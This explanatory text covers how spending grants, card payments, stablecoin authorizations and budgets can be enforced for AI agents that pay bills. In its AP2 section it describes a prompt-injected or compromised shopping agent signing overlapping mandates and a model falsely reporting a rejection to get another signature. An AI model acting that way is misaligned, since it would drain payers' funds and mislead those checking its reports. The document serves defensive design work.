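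The eBay researchers avoid this problem by assuming strongly consistent storage, in which every user sees a change as soon as it takes effect. One way to achieve this is to give each grant a home region. If the issuer assigns invoice 4417's grant to Virginia, Frankfurt has to send any request for it there. Another way is to keep copies in at least three regions and require a majority to agree before the executor pays. This still works when one region fails, but every payment has to wait for messages between regions.

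Either method might add 100 ms, far more than the 1 ms that the register took in eBay's simulation. The delay doesn't matter for a supplier's bill. A company selling access to data at a fraction of a cent per request might care about it, and might reasonably accept an occasional double payment to avoid the delay.

A grant could be used twice if its home region fails. If Frankfurt's copy is 50 ms behind when Virginia goes down, Frankfurt will still list as "issued" any grants that Virginia reserved in those last 50 ms. Before Frankfurt takes over, the company should compare recent payments with the bank's records or refuse all grants issued before the failure.

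### How long to keep a used nonce

The executor must keep a record of a used nonce for at least as long as it would otherwise accept the grant. eBay's register can delete a nonce after 60 seconds because the verifier also rejects any mandate more than 60 seconds old. But the grant for invoice 4417 is valid from Wednesday to Friday, so if the firm's developer copied the 60-second setting, the agent could redeem the grant again a minute after the first payment.

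The eBay researchers suggest tolerating clock differences of about 5 seconds, but they don't mention keeping nonces longer to match. Suppose an agent uses a mandate one second after its timestamp. The register deletes the nonce 61 seconds after the timestamp, but the tolerance lets the verifier accept the mandate until 65 seconds, so a replay would succeed during those four seconds. The register should therefore keep each nonce until the expiry time plus the full tolerance, with some time to spare.

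In the researchers' algorithm, a verifier with a slow clock accepts mandates for too long. They also warn that a slow clock could cause the verifier to reject valid mandates, but it is a fast clock that would do this.

For most firms, the simplest policy is to never delete anything from the register. A firm with 1,200 bills a year, at a kilobyte each, adds 1.2 MB a year. A payment processor handling 10,000 grants a second would add about 100 GB a day at eBay's 120 bytes per nonce, so it would probably want to delete expired entries.

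The effect of accidentally losing an entry depends on how the register works. In eBay's design, a missing nonce counts as unused, so if the server restarts and loses its memory, every unexpired mandate can be used again. If a register lists every grant from the moment of issue, a missing entry leads to a refusal, so an accidental deletion delays a payment but can't repeat one.

Restoring a backup is dangerous under either design because it can make a used grant valid again. If the firm's database fails on Friday afternoon and an administrator restores Thursday night's copy, the grant for invoice 4417 goes back to "issued", even though the executor paid the invoice on Friday morning. The administrator should keep the executor switched off until someone has compared the restored register with the bank's record of Friday's payments.

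## Which payment systems enforce the terms of a grant

The grant for invoice 4417 specifies a payee, an amount, an order and a deadline, but the payment system checks only some of these. Even if the executor marks the grant as used and sends a single request for $1,840.00, a different sum can leave the firm's account.

With a bank transfer, this is a small problem. The executor tells the bank how much to send and to which account, and Northgate can't collect more afterwards. The bank doesn't check the order or the deadline, but the executor has just done so. With cards, and with most stablecoin payments by agents (stablecoins are blockchain tokens designed to hold a fixed value, usually a dollar), the payer hands over an authorization that someone else uses to collect the money, and whoever collects it decides anything the authorization leaves open.

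### Authorization and capture on a card

A card payment has two steps. In the authorization, the merchant asks the card issuer to approve an amount, and the issuer sets it aside. In the capture, the merchant collects the money. According to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*, the capture normally follows within 24 hours, but hotels, airlines and car rental companies can wait up to 31 days.

The card's spending limits apply only to the authorization. Once the issuer approves it, the capture always succeeds, even if the firm has since cancelled the card. A grant that expires on Friday can therefore ensure that Northgate gets its authorization by Friday, but not that the money moves by then. Stripe's *Issuing authorizations* adds that a merchant may still capture a payment after the authorization has expired and Stripe has released the money it had set aside.

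The amount can change too.

| What Northgate does | What the firm pays | Can the firm's software refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Captures in several parts | $1,840.00 in total, in up to 50 charges | No |
| Asks for a higher authorization | $1,886.00, if it adds $46.00 for delivery | Yes |
| Captures more than the authorized amount | Up to $2,116.00 on a Visa card | No |
| Forces a capture without an authorization | Whatever Northgate enters, unless the firm disputes it | No |

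Multiple captures are meant for orders that ship separately. Stripe allows up to 50 on one authorization, and their total can't exceed the authorized amount (*Capture a payment multiple times*). If Northgate delivers the brochures in two loads and captures $920.00 for each, the firm pays the right total. But software that expects one charge per grant might report the second as fraud.

Overcapture, in which a merchant captures more than the authorized amount, is worse for the payer. Stripe's *Capture more than the authorized amount on a payment* lists each card network's limits. For online payments, Visa allows most merchants outside the European Economic Area an extra 15%, and restaurants and taxis 20%. Mastercard allows 30%, but only to restaurants in the United States charging US cards. The merchant doesn't need a second authorization, so the firm's software cannot decline the extra amount.

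Card issuers have to accept these charges. Airwallex's *Handle Overcaptures*, written for businesses that issue cards through the company, warns that an overcapture can exceed a card's transaction limit and make the account balance negative. On invoice 4417, an extra 15% would be $276.00, three times the 5% margin that was already a bad deal for the firm. Some networks forbid overcapture when the merchant should have known the final total. Northgate did know it, so the firm might win a dispute, but it would have to pay first.

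A lower card limit doesn't help, because with a limit of $1,600.00 the issuer would decline the original authorization for $1,840.00. The firm's only option is to compare each captured amount with its grant afterwards.

The firm's software can also fail to refuse an authorization in time. Stripe gives it two seconds to respond and then applies a default, which the firm should set to "decline". If Stripe doesn't respond in time, the card network may approve the payment, and Stripe tells businesses to treat it as approved. Stripe also notes that a merchant's bank can force through a capture with no linked authorization, which bypasses the software's check.

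### Single-use virtual cards

A single-use virtual card is a card number that stops working after one successful authorization. Adyen, a payments company, then blocks the card permanently, according to its article *What's the difference between single and multi-use virtual cards?* A declined attempt leaves the card usable, but cancelling a successful authorization doesn't make it usable again. If Northgate's checkout authorizes the card, cancels because of a software error and tries again, the second attempt will fail.

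Many merchants first test a card with an authorization of $1 or less that they never capture. If this counted as the card's one use, the real payment would fail. Under Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls*, such a test therefore doesn't count as a payment, but a single-use card allows only one test.

A thief who gets the card number before Northgate charges it can still spend $1,840.00 at any merchant the card's settings allow. Stripe lets a business restrict the card to certain merchant categories, but another printer would presumably be in the same category as Northgate. To restrict the card to Northgate, the firm's software has to compare the merchant's identifier with the grant during authorization.

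### Payment tokens from Stripe and OpenAI

The shared payment token described earlier names one seller but has a maximum amount instead of an exact one. Stripe expects the agent to set the maximum to the order total.

The token may also allow more than one charge. Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* defines "consumed" as having reached the amount limit, and the record keeps a running total of what the seller has captured. This suggests that a seller who charged $1,000.00 to a token for $1,840.00 could later charge the other $840.00. Stripe's *Class*, a reference page for programmers, says that an expired token can't be used to confirm a payment, but it doesn't say that a payment confirmed before the deadline must also be captured before it. The same page lists a field for an interval after which the amount limit resets, which would make a token with that setting a standing permission.

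OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* does a similar job for purchases in ChatGPT. OpenAI sends the buyer's card details to the merchant's payment processor, along with an "allowance" that limits their use. The processor returns a token, which OpenAI passes to the merchant at checkout. The allowance has six required fields: a reason, a maximum amount, a currency, a checkout session, a merchant and an expiry time. The only permitted reason is `one_time`, which means nobody should reuse the token for another purchase. The merchant can charge any amount up to the maximum.

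The checkout session identifies a purchase, but its identifier isn't a hash of the order, so it can stay the same if the basket changes during the session. A hash of the order would no longer match.

Large merchants that store card numbers in their own vaults can receive the card details directly. The merchant then applies the grant's limit itself, although it would gain from exceeding it. A merchant that did so would risk disputes and damage to its reputation, but the buyer has less protection than when a separate processor checks the charge.

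| Term | Single-use virtual card | Stripe's shared payment token | OpenAI's delegated payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | Open, unless the firm's software checks it | One seller | One merchant |
| Amount | A ceiling on the authorization | A ceiling on the total captured | A ceiling |
| Order | Not included | An optional reference, such as a cart number | A checkout session number |
| Deadline | Applies to the authorization | Applies to confirming the payment | An expiry time for the token |

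None of these fixes the exact amount or the contents of the order. The executor can still use them safely for most purchases if it checks the order first, then creates the card or token with a ceiling equal to the total in the grant.

### How an agent pays through x402

With a stablecoin, a smart contract called the token contract keeps the list of balances and moves tokens when it receives a valid signature. No card issuer approves each charge. The contract for USDC, Circle's dollar stablecoin, checks the fields that the payer's wallet has signed. An AP2 mandate or a spending grant affects the contract only if its terms are in those fields.

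Agents often pay this way through x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It takes its name from the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", and lets a program pay for a single web request. x402's *Facilitator* describes the steps:

1. The agent requests some data from a seller's server.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its payment terms, including the price and the payee's address.
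3. The agent repeats the request with a signed payment authorization attached.
4. The server checks the authorization, usually through a facilitator, a service that verifies payments and submits them to the blockchain.
5. The server prepares the data.
6. The facilitator submits the payment and waits for the blockchain to confirm it.
7. The server sends the data to the agent.

The facilitator never holds the money. x402's *Exact* describes the most common form of x402, in which the buyer signs for exactly the advertised price, whereas the amount set on a card is a maximum.

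The seller can still be underpaid on Solana, one of the supported blockchains. The network reports success each time someone submits the same transaction, even though it moves the money only once, so a dishonest buyer could get several files for the price of one. x402's software now keeps a record of recent Solana payments for 120 seconds and rejects repeats, but a merchant that submits its own payments has to build this check itself.

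### Allowances, EIP-3009 and Permit2

How much the token contract enforces depends on the kind of authorization.

An ERC-20 allowance, the standing permission described earlier, caps the amount but has no deadline and lets the spender choose the recipient. A related standard, ERC-2612, lets the owner create an allowance with a signature that expires. The expiry only limits when the signature can be used to create the allowance, so a spender who submits it in time can still take the money months later.

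Ethereum's *ERC-3009*, formerly labelled EIP-3009, lets a payer authorize a specific transfer. The payer signs six fields: the payer, the payee, the amount, a start time, an end time and a nonce. The contract rejects a nonce that the payer has already used.

The standard has two versions of this transfer. The first, `transferWithAuthorization`, is a bearer authorization that anyone can submit, while only the payee can submit the second, `receiveWithAuthorization`. The standard recommends the second for programs that process deposits. With the first, an attacker could copy an authorization from the list of pending transactions and submit it directly to the token contract. The tokens would arrive, but the program wouldn't record the deposit. x402 uses the first version by default because the facilitator, not the payee, submits the payment.

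For tokens that don't support EIP-3009, x402 uses Permit2, a contract from Uniswap, the company behind a cryptocurrency exchange. The owner first gives Permit2 an allowance, usually unlimited, and then signs a message for each payment. According to Uniswap's *Signature Transfer*, the message sets a maximum amount, and the spender supplies the recipient and the actual amount. The owner can also sign extra data called a witness, such as the merchant's address, but this helps only if the spender's contract checks it. Uniswap warns that if a contract accepts any valid message without checking who submitted it, an attacker can redirect the funds.

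### The authority gap

You, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Unbound*, measured the difference between what a payer agrees to and what the signature allows. Their paper, published in November, calls this difference the authority gap. For a mandate M, a signature σ and a payment method K, the definition is:

```
Ex(M, σ) = Auth_K(σ) \ Auth(M)
```

Auth_K(σ) is the set of outcomes that somebody holding the signature could bring about on the blockchain. Auth(M) is the set of outcomes the mandate permits, and the backslash means "minus". If nothing remains after the subtraction, the signature enforces the mandate exactly. The mandate here has nearly the same fields as a spending grant, plus the blockchain and the token.

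Suppose the firm agrees to pay Northgate 1,840 USDC by Friday. The researchers' nine classes of violation would look like this:

| Class | What happens |
|---|---|
| Payee | The tokens go to someone other than Northgate. |
| Overdraw | One transfer moves more than 1,840. |
| Total | Several transfers together move more than 1,840. |
| Late | A transfer takes place after Friday. |
| Redeemer | Someone other than the chosen facilitator submits the payment. |
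| Order | Northgate's software accepts the payment for a different invoice of the same amount. |
| Chain | A transfer takes place on another blockchain. |
| Residual | Further transfers remain possible after Northgate has its money. |
| Revoke | A transfer takes place after the firm has cancelled the authorization. |

The limits in the table don't cover every term of a grant. A spender with an allowance of 1,840 USDC could take 920 twice without breaking any of them, even though the firm had agreed to a single payment of 1,840.

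You et al. predicted which classes of attack each of 12 payment methods would prevent, then tested the predictions. They copied the code of USDC, Permit2 and a Coinbase escrow system from Base, Coinbase's blockchain network, and ran it on a local test system. For each method, they generated 300 mandates with random amounts of up to 1,000 USDC and time windows from 30 seconds to a day. For each mandate, they tried an honest payment and then one attack from each class. Two of the 108 combinations of method and class didn't apply to the test system, which left 106 × 300 = 31,800 attack trials. All matched the predictions, and all 3,600 honest payments went through for the exact amount.

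The number of trials makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Each attack worked on all 300 mandates or on none, so the researchers suggest reading the results as 106 checks of how the code behaves. They also wrote the predictions, attacks and scoring themselves, but the behaviour follows directly from published code, so it would be surprising if someone else got different results.

Five of the 12 methods show the main differences:

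| What the payer signs | Attacks that worked | Who can submit the payment | Does the request show the merchant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited ERC-20 allowance | Payee, overdraw, total, late, order, residual | The chosen spender | No |
| Permit2 transfer | Payee, order | The chosen spender | No |
| EIP-3009 transfer, as in x402 | Redeemer, order | Anyone | Yes |
| EIP-3009 transfer with the terms hashed into the nonce | Redeemer | Anyone | Yes |
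| Mandatelock, the researchers' own contract | None | The chosen facilitator | No |

The second row is the most worrying for a payer. Much like a spending grant, a Permit2 signature works once, for a limited amount and a limited time, but an attacker who takes over the facilitator can redirect the money to themselves. With x402's usual method, such an attacker can at worst interfere with a payment to the right merchant.

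### Putting the order in the nonce

EIP-3009 has no field for an order number, and x402's software picks the nonce at random. If two invoices are for the same amount, Northgate can't tell from the blockchain which one a payment was for.

The token contract checks only that the nonce is new. The payer can therefore put any value of the right length there, including a hash:

1. The firm's software hashes the terms, including Northgate's address, the amount, the deadline, the invoice number and a digest of the invoice.
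2. It uses this hash as the nonce and signs the authorization.
3. Northgate computes the same hash from its own copy of the terms.
4. Northgate looks for a payment with that nonce and marks invoice 4417 as paid only if it finds one.

The signature covers the nonce, so it now covers the order too. A payment for another invoice or a lower amount would have a different nonce. In the experiment, this change alone cut successful order attacks from 300 out of 300 to none, without an extra contract or any change to the token.

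Two purchases with identical terms would have the same nonce, so the token contract would refuse the second. Each purchase therefore needs its own order number. The issuer still has to check for duplicate invoices, because the same invoice with a different deadline would have a different nonce.

A merchant can also solve the problem by recording which nonce came with each request. According to earlier research that You and colleagues cite, most x402 sellers check only the payee and the amount.

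### Why restricting the submitter can require another contract

Even with the hash, an outsider can submit the payment unless the payer uses `receiveWithAuthorization`, which accepts submissions only from the payee.

That works if Northgate submits its own payments, but many sellers leave this to a facilitator. Northgate's account can't make the required call to the token contract during a transaction the facilitator started, because an ordinary blockchain account can't run code. Naming the facilitator as the payee would satisfy the token contract, but the facilitator would then receive the money.

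The solution is to name a third account, a smart contract, which can run code. The facilitator calls this contract, which checks that the caller is the right facilitator, collects the tokens and passes them on to Northgate. If Northgate had its own receiving contract, that contract could do the checking and the payer would still see Northgate's address, but a small supplier is unlikely to have one.

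### Payments on Base in 2026

To find out which methods people use, You and colleagues sampled 26,653 EIP-3009 payments in USDC on Base from 60 short periods between 4 May and 16 November 2026. They could read the signed terms of 23,156 payments, and registered x402 facilitators had submitted 97.8% of those.

In the full sample, 98.7% of the authorizations used a bearer path, `transferWithAuthorization`. Coinbase's facilitator handled most of the traffic, but the share was 98.8% among the payments with readable terms that others handled, so Coinbase's choices don't explain the result.

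These figures describe exposure. The researchers didn't observe anyone stealing or misusing an authorization, and a thief couldn't have redirected the money. But someone with a copy could submit the payment before the facilitator does, so that the facilitator's attempt fails and the seller may refuse to deliver. They could also keep the authorization and submit it later.

At payment, the median authorization was valid for another 296 seconds, which fits x402's default limit of five minutes, but 0.6% were valid for more than 30 days.

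Confusion between orders is more plausible. The researchers compared payments within 20-second slices of their sample. In 40.1% of cases, another authorization in the same slice had the same payer, payee and amount, and was valid at the same time. A seller that checks only the payee and the amount can't tell such payments apart.

The median payment was $0.0055, and 99% were under a dollar. At half a cent, a delayed payment hardly matters, and the bearer method is a reasonable choice. That method would be a worse choice for invoice 4417 if the signature stayed valid from Wednesday to Friday. The firm can avoid this by keeping the signing key in the executor, which signs the blockchain authorization only when it is ready to pay and makes it valid for five minutes. The grant itself can still last until Friday.

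### Mandatelock

Mandatelock is a small contract that You and colleagues wrote to close all nine gaps. The payer signs a `receiveWithAuthorization` that names Mandatelock as the recipient and uses the hashed terms as its nonce. The facilitator then sends the terms and the signature to the contract. Mandatelock checks the token, the caller and the time, recomputes the nonce from the terms and collects the tokens. In the same transaction, it forwards the exact amount to the merchant and logs the nonce and the order number. If any step fails, the blockchain undoes the whole transaction. The contract has no owner and nobody can upgrade it, so it has no administrator who could be bribed or hacked.

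The researchers made 12,000 attempts to pay through Mandatelock using USDC's actual code. In 10,800 of these, they had changed one of the terms after signing, and Mandatelock rejected every one. Of the other 1,200, it accepted the 233 in which the caller and the time were also correct.

Mandatelock uses 98,084 units of gas, which measures the computation a transaction needs. This is 25% more than a transfer that only the payee can submit, because the tokens move twice and the facilitator must send more data. At the prices the researchers used, the difference is $0.00018. Total settlement costs would be 16% of the median payment on Base, compared with 13% for an ordinary x402 transfer. That might matter to someone selling data for half a cent, but the cost is trivial for a payment of $1,840.

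Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol already hashes the payment terms and restricts who can submit the payment, but only 0.5% of the sampled payments used it. It needs 151,358 units of gas, but it can hold money in escrow and handle refunds, which Mandatelock can't. For an order of brochures that might never arrive, the escrow is probably worth the extra fraction of a cent.

You et al. also proved that, for contracts built this way, an attacker's chance of causing a payment that breaks the mandate is at most the chance of forging the payer's signature plus the chance of finding two sets of terms with the same hash. Every payment through the contract needs a valid signature on a nonce that the contract computes from the terms. To change the terms, an attacker must therefore either forge the payer's signature on a new nonce or find other terms that produce the same nonce.

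The theorem has four assumptions:

- The token contract behaves as specified. This is true of the current version of USDC, but Circle can change the code.
- The payer has an ordinary account that runs no code of its own, and nobody can forge its signatures.
- Nobody can find two sets of terms with the same hash.
- The signing software signs only terms that the user has approved, computes the nonce from those terms and confirms that it is on the right blockchain.

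The last assumption is the weakest in practice, because Mandatelock enforces whatever terms the software signs. In a system with spending grants, the issuer and the executor have to make this assumption true.

### The wallet shows the contract instead of the merchant

Naming Mandatelock as the recipient makes the payment harder for a person to check. The researchers opened the same order in version 13.33.0 of MetaMask's browser wallet. For a direct payment, the approval screen showed the merchant's address. For a payment through Mandatelock, it showed the contract's address and not the merchant's. When the researchers changed the order, only the nonce changed on the screen, and nobody could be expected to interpret that long string of characters.

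A user who approves such a request can't tell whether the money will go to Northgate or to a thief. The test covered only one version of MetaMask, on a local network and without the security lookups the wallet normally makes online. But the signed message doesn't contain the merchant's address, so another wallet would need extra information to show the user where the money will go.

You et al. propose sending the full terms to the wallet along with the request. The wallet would hash them, check that the hash matches the nonce, and then display the merchant, the amount and the order. Until wallets do this, anyone who pays through a facilitator has to accept a tradeoff. The researchers' stricter version of Permit2 prevents all nine violations and includes the merchant in the request, but it requires the payer to leave a standing allowance with Permit2.

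A firm with its own issuer and executor can avoid the choice. The bookkeeper approves "Northgate Print, $1,840.00" on the issuer's screen, so nobody has to read an address in a browser wallet. The executor's code then computes the nonce from the same grant and signs.

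## Preventing many valid grants from adding up to a large loss

Suppose the firm lets its issuer approve any payment under $1,000 to a listed supplier without asking a person. A dishonest employee at one supplier sends ten false bills for $900 each. The agent requests ten grants, the issuer signs them, and the executor pays each one once, for the exact amount, to the right account. The firm loses $9,000, although every payment followed the rules. This is stacking, which means obtaining or combining several valid grants so that their total exceeds what the payer meant to allow.

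*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which nobody is dishonest. A purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90 in one day, each within the $100 limit, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. A program that checks each purchase separately can't detect this, however accurate it is, because it doesn't track the total. *SoK* describes the same problem in blockchain payments, where an agent can exceed the intended limit by repeating, splitting or carefully timing individually valid payments.

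| Kind of stacking | Example | Total | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split purchase | A supplier bills a $9,000 job as ten invoices of $900. | $9,000 | An approval threshold on the running total |
| Duplicate grants | The agent's request for invoice 4417 times out, so it asks again and gets two grants. | $3,680 | One live grant per obligation |
| Overlapping alternatives | The agent gets a $1,840 grant for each of three printers that could do the same job. | $5,520 | One live grant per obligation |
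| Several agents on one budget | Two agents each find a $2,500 budget unspent and get grants for $2,000. | $4,000 | A shared budget that reserves money at issue |
| Authority passed on | An agent that may spend $2,000 lets each of three helper agents spend $2,000. | $6,000 | Deducting the helpers' allowances from the agent's |

### One live grant per obligation

An obligation is something the firm should pay for once, such as invoice 4417. The issuer stores an identifier for the obligation with every grant and does not sign a second grant for the same obligation while the first could still lead to a payment. The database should enforce this with a uniqueness rule, so that two simultaneous requests can't both succeed.

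Checking invoice numbers can catch two grants for the same invoice, but not grants to three printers for the same job, because each printer would send a different invoice. Purchase order 2093 covers the brochures whichever printer gets the job, so the issuer should allow only one live grant for it. If the agent switches printers, the issuer has to cancel the old grant before issuing a new one.

Some orders have several genuine invoices. If Northgate delivers the brochures in two loads and bills $920.00 for each, a rule of one payment per order would block the second bill. The issuer can instead track the order's unpaid balance and refuse any grant that would take the total above $1,840.00. This also catches Northgate sending the same bill again under a new number.

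### Reserving the money at issue

A firm with a $2,500 daily budget might receive ten requests for $900 grants within a minute. If it deducts each grant from the budget only when the executor pays, the issuer will check all ten requests against the full $2,500 and sign $9,000 of grants. If it deducts each grant when the issuer signs, the issuer will refuse the third request, because three grants would total $2,700.

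*APEX* (2026) describes a system for agents that pay for access to online services. The system counts only settled and consumed payments towards the daily budget, so an agent doesn't use up its budget by asking for prices. That works if the system checks the budget again just before each payment. An executor could do the same, and the firm's loss would stay under $2,500. But the firm would have approved bills it couldn't pay that day, and it would pay whichever ones the agent presented first.

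As with the register of used nonces, the check and the change should be a single database command:

```
UPDATE budget SET reserved = reserved + :amount
WHERE id = :budget AND :amount > 0
  AND spent + reserved + :amount <= cap
```

When the executor pays, the amount moves from "reserved" to "spent". If the grant expires unused, the amount returns to the budget. If nobody knows whether the bank paid, the amount stays reserved. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) has the same rule for agents that spend money on each other's behalf. Its system reserves the maximum charge in advance and releases it only on verified proof that the charge had no effect. If no proof arrives, the system may write the amount off but may not spend it again.

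The amount of each grant must be positive, because a grant for minus $5,000 would increase the firm's budget. *Concordat* (2026), which describes software for coordinating AI agents, reports a similar bug. Version 0.0.3 of the software accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by handing a negative one to another agent.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested what happens when several agents draw on one budget at the same time. Spending exceeded the limit in all 30 trials when the agents shared a counter without a lock, and in none of 30 when the counter was properly locked. The budgets were for the cost of running language models, not for paying suppliers, but the programming error is the same. Khan also collected 63 confirmed budget overruns from public bug reports on 21 software projects. Because Khan searched specifically for overruns, the collection doesn't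 show how common they are.

Reserving early ties up money that other bills might need. Khan's software reserved four to six times the actual cost by default, because the price of a model's answer isn't known in advance. Exact grants avoid that waste, and a grant with a ceiling needs to reserve only that ceiling. More seriously, an attacker who controls the agent could request grants and never redeem them, leaving no budget for real bills. The firm can limit how many unredeemed grants each agent may hold.

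### Several agents and one budget

*Global Coherence* (2026) proves with a short example that agents can't protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. If two agents share a budget of 10 and each validly spends 6, together they spend 12. One fix is a single ledger that checks the total. The other is to give each agent a fixed quota, so that the quotas add up to the budget. Quotas let the agents work without consulting a ledger, but one agent can't use what another has left over.

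*Agent Contracts* (2026) reduces this waste by holding back a reserve, typically 10–15% of the budget, and returning each agent's unused share to a common pool when it finishes. For a firm with one issuer, a ledger is simpler and wastes nothing, because the issuer already sees every request. Quotas make more sense for a company whose issuers in different regions can't wait for each other.

### Thresholds, counts and rates

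A daily budget of $2,500 would limit the dishonest supplier to two false bills on the first day, but two more could go through the next day. The firm should therefore apply the approval threshold to each supplier's running total. If a person has to approve any bill that takes a supplier's automatic payments above $1,000 in 30 days, the first $900 bill goes through and the second goes to the bookkeeper. Suppliers that regularly bill more need a higher threshold, based on what the firm normally buys from them, so that the bookkeeper doesn't go back to reviewing every bill.

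Limits on the number of payments catch some patterns that limits on total spending miss. Twenty bills for $45 each come to only $900, but a supplier that usually sends one bill a month has no obvious reason to send twenty. A limit on automatic grants per hour across all suppliers slows an attacker who spreads payments among many payees. Legitimate bills will sometimes exceed either limit at the end of the month, so the system should then ask the bookkeeper rather than refuse the payment outright.

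The issuer also has to repeat the check when the total changes. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurer that refers accounts with more than $250,000 of past losses to a manager. The first document lists $210,000, so the account passes. A later document adds $75,000, but nobody repeats the check. Northgate could do something similar, even innocently, by billing $980 for a job and then $46 for delivery. Each invoice is under $1,000, but the order comes to $1,026.

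The insurer and office supplies examples are illustrations, not measured cases. Three of the paper's four authors have email addresses at runctrl.ai and may have a commercial interest in the monitoring they propose.

### Exposure with and without a daily cap

A designer can combine these limits into one figure. Exposure is the most that could still be lost through live grants and those that can be issued before anyone intervenes:

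```
exposure = min(L + r × T, B)
```

L is the total value of live grants, r is the value of grants the issuer can sign automatically per hour, and T is the number of hours before someone notices the problem and stops it. B is the most the budget allows in those T hours. Without a budget, the exposure is L + r × T.

Suppose the grant for invoice 4417 is live when an attacker takes over the agent, so L is $1,840. The issuer automatically signs at most four grants an hour, each for $900, so r is $3,600 an hour.

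| Time until someone intervenes | Without a cap | With a $2,500 daily cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $5,440 | $2,500 |
| 8 hours | $30,640 | $2,500 |
| 63 hours (Friday evening to Monday morning) | $228,640 | $7,500 |

Without the cap, the firm depends on somebody noticing quickly, which is a poor thing to depend on over a weekend.

The figures with the cap assume that the budget counts all live grants plus everything paid in the previous 24 hours. If the budget reset at midnight, the weekend would include four allowances instead of three, for a total of $10,000. If it counted only grants signed that day, a grant signed on Wednesday and still live on Friday could be spent in addition to Friday's $2,500.

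These are worst cases. The attacker needs a payee that will share the money, and the $1,840.00 goes to Northgate, which is probably owed it. The cap would also block a genuine bill for $4,000, so a person would have to approve that bill separately. The firm should add that $4,000 to the exposure while the grant is live.

### AP2's rule against overlapping mandates

The main stacking risk in AP2 is that an agent uses one open mandate for several purchases. To prevent this, AP2 requires the agent to wait for a rejection receipt before trying again, so the protection depends on the agent following the rule.

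AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* describes the threat as a malicious or prompt-injected shopping agent that approves several checkouts, but it places the duty not to sign overlapping mandates on the agent's "non-deterministic portion", meaning the language model. Elsewhere, AP2 assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible. An attacker who can make the model buy the wrong thing can presumably also make it sign overlapping mandates.

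AP2's *Implementation Considerations* describes a better safeguard, in which the model has to call ordinary code as a tool, and that code verifies each closed mandate before signing it. The agent's developer can also delegate this job to another company. AP2 doesn't set out the procedure, but the code would need to do roughly the following:

1. Look up the open mandate and find any closed mandate that is still waiting for a receipt.
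2. Refuse to sign if there is one.
3. Otherwise, record the new closed mandate as pending, and only then sign it.
4. Clear the record only after verifying a signed receipt that rejects that particular mandate.

AP2 requires protecting the receipts so that the model can't alter them. Otherwise, a confused model could report a rejection that never happened and get another signature.

This arrangement is close to having a separate issuer, but AP2 presents it as one possible implementation. A company that receives a closed mandate can't tell from the signature whether any code checked for overlaps, so the payer is safer if the credential provider also refuses overlapping mandates.

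### Repeated payments and budgets in AP2

Some open mandates are meant for repeated use. The recurrence constraint sets how often the agent may pay, from daily to annually or "on demand", and can include a maximum number of payments. The budget constraint caps the total amount spent. To evaluate it, a verifier adds the requested amount to the amounts in all earlier closed mandates and accepts the payment only if the sum is within the maximum. It then adds the amount to the running total. Each payment counts from approval, so a slow settlement doesn't make the budget look unspent.

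The credential provider and the card network, if one is involved, have to check these constraints, so each needs the running total. AP2 doesn't specify who keeps the authoritative copy. Suppose a user approves a $1,000 budget and allows two cards from different providers. If each provider counts only the payments it sees, the agent can spend $1,000 on each card. A user can avoid this by allowing only one card per budget.

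Each budget also covers only its own open mandate, so a user who approves five mandates with budgets of $1,000 each has authorized $5,000. AP2 recommends that the agent give users a way to manage their active mandates, which might help them notice the total, but AP2 has no constraint that caps spending across several mandates.

Developers have a few other details to settle:

- The recurrence check passes if the maximum is greater than or equal to the "current occurrences". If a developer counts only earlier payments, a maximum of 12 allows 13.
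- The maximum number is optional. A mandate that allows payments on demand, with no maximum and no budget, lets the agent pay as often as it likes until the mandate expires.
- Read literally, the overlap rule would forbid the second payment of a monthly series, because a successful first payment never produces a rejection receipt. Recurring mandates are presumably an exception.

### ActWithin and corrections to a batch of payments

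The rule of one live grant per obligation assumes that the issuer can cancel a grant before signing a replacement. *ActWithin* (November 2026) deals with cases where it can't. A payer approves a batch of payments and some alternatives, then leaves. Someone later chooses between the alternatives, but the payments fall due before the executor can verify the choice.

In the main example, an agent has to make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves the original recipient and one replacement recipient for each payment, and allows at most one correction. Suppose the firm then replaces the recipient of the 12-unit payment. The correct plan is to pay 12 to the new recipient and 4 to each of the other three original recipients. A compromised agent still holds valid authority for all eight possible payments.

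Capping the total paid to replacement recipients would not stop an attacker from sending all 24 units to the wrong people. The cap must be at least 12 units to allow the correct payment, but three unwanted replacements of 4 units each also fit under that cap. The attacker can therefore pay 12 units to the outdated recipient and 4 to each of the three unwanted replacements.

A limit on the number of replacements works better. If only one replacement payment can go through, the attacker can pay 12 to the outdated recipient and 4 to one unwanted replacement. The other two payments can only go to their correct recipients, so wrong payments total at most 16.

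An executor that doesn't know the current plan can't limit the loss to less than 16 units. One of the five plans the payer approved replaces the recipient of one 4-unit payment and keeps the original recipients of the 12-unit payment and the other two 4-unit payments. The executor has to accept this sequence of payments when that plan is current. If the firm has instead chosen to correct the 12-unit payment, the attacker can submit exactly the same sequence. The executor sees the same requests and balances, so it has to accept them in this case too, and 12 + 4 = 16 units go to the wrong recipients.

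When a correction changes the recipient but not the amount, the worst wrong totals for a batch with up to q corrections are:

```
with an amount cap:   H + K
with a count limit:   H + S
```

H is the sum of the q largest payments, which is also the smallest amount cap that permits every approved plan. S is the sum of the next q largest. K is the largest total an attacker can make from the payments outside the top q without exceeding H. In the example, H is 12, S is 4 and K is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. The count limit helps whenever K is larger than S. It makes no difference if all the payments are equal or if the payer allows corrections to at least half of them.

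The greatest possible reduction for a batch of n payments, when n is more than 2q, is (n − 2q) / (2(n − q)). For four payments and one correction, that is one third. The reduction from 24 to 16 in the paper's example is also one third, so it is the largest the count limit can achieve in that case.

The researchers calculated the reduction for payment amounts from 356,613 simulated transactions in AMLSim, IBM's simulator for money-laundering research, and for 1,980 amounts from controlled test scenarios. They grouped the amounts into batches, invented the replacement recipients, and allowed corrections to a quarter of each batch.

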